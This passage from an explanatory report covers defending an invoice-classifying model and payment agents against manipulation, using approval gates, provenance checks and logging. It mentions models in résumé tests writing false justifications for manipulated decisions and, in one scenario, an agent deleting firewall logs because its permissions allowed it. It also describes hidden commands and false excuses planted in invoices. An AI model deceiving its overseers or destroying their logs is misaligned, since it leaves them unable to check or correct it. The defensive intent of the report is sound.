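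The six agencies avoid this problem by having the system's designers or operators, not the AI system, decide when a person must approve something. The wholesaler should require approval based on a fact that the label can't change, such as an account number that is not on file or an amount above €10,000. Suppose 40 messages a day request payment to an unknown account, and a clerk spends ten minutes on each, phoning the supplier on the number in the company's own records. The calls take nearly seven hours a day and cost about €200 at €30 an hour. If two of the three harmful errors a day in the invented risk chain involve an unknown account, the calls reduce the expected loss from €1,200 to €400.

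The third error would still get through. It might be an inflated invoice from a real supplier with the correct account number, and only someone who knows what the wholesaler ordered could catch it.

Alt and colleagues suggest showing the user the reason for an action the model proposes, for example by displaying the passage that triggered it. This would help with a hidden command, because the clerk would see a sentence that does not belong in an invoice. It would help less with a false excuse, since the clerk would read the same persuasive sentence that misled the model. The clerk should see the original document and the result of the account check before any explanation from the model, because models in the résumé tests readily wrote false justifications for manipulated decisions.

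### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output and any tool use. He expects attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls could reveal an attack early. The Cline case fits this expectation. The nightly job failed in suspicious ways about two weeks before somebody published the altered program, although nobody has proved how the attacker got in.

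A classifier without tools has no failed tool calls, but the wholesaler could look for other signs, such as answers outside the four labels, groups of similar messages with the same account number, scores just below the fraud threshold, and messages that a clerk moved to another queue. The moved messages are probably the most useful, because each one is a known classifier error.

Each log entry should contain both the original file and the extracted text, since hidden text shows up only when someone compares the two. It should also record the prompt and the model version, because without the version nobody could tell whether a rise in wrong labels came from a new attack or a new model. The *AI Insights* page warns that tests and safeguards rarely transfer fully between model versions or vendors, so the wholesaler should repeat its tests after every update.

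Storing the log is cheap, since 5,000 messages a day at 200 KB each take up about 1 GB. The greater risk is that the log becomes a second collection of bank details and contracts, which needs the same protection as the mailbox. Alt and colleagues advise operators to handle the text that people enter into a model with care. A short retention period would limit what a thief could take, but also how far back an investigator could look.

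The six agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, an employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

Even in an intact log, the attacker's payments in the purchasing scenario appear under the agent's own trusted identity and look like normal work. The agencies also warn that agents produce very long, repetitive logs that are hard to search for useful information. The wholesaler's classifier produces one label per message, so a clerk can check a random sample of a day's labels against the original messages. But when an agent reads, plans and pays in a dozen steps, checking a single case could take longer than doing the work by hand.
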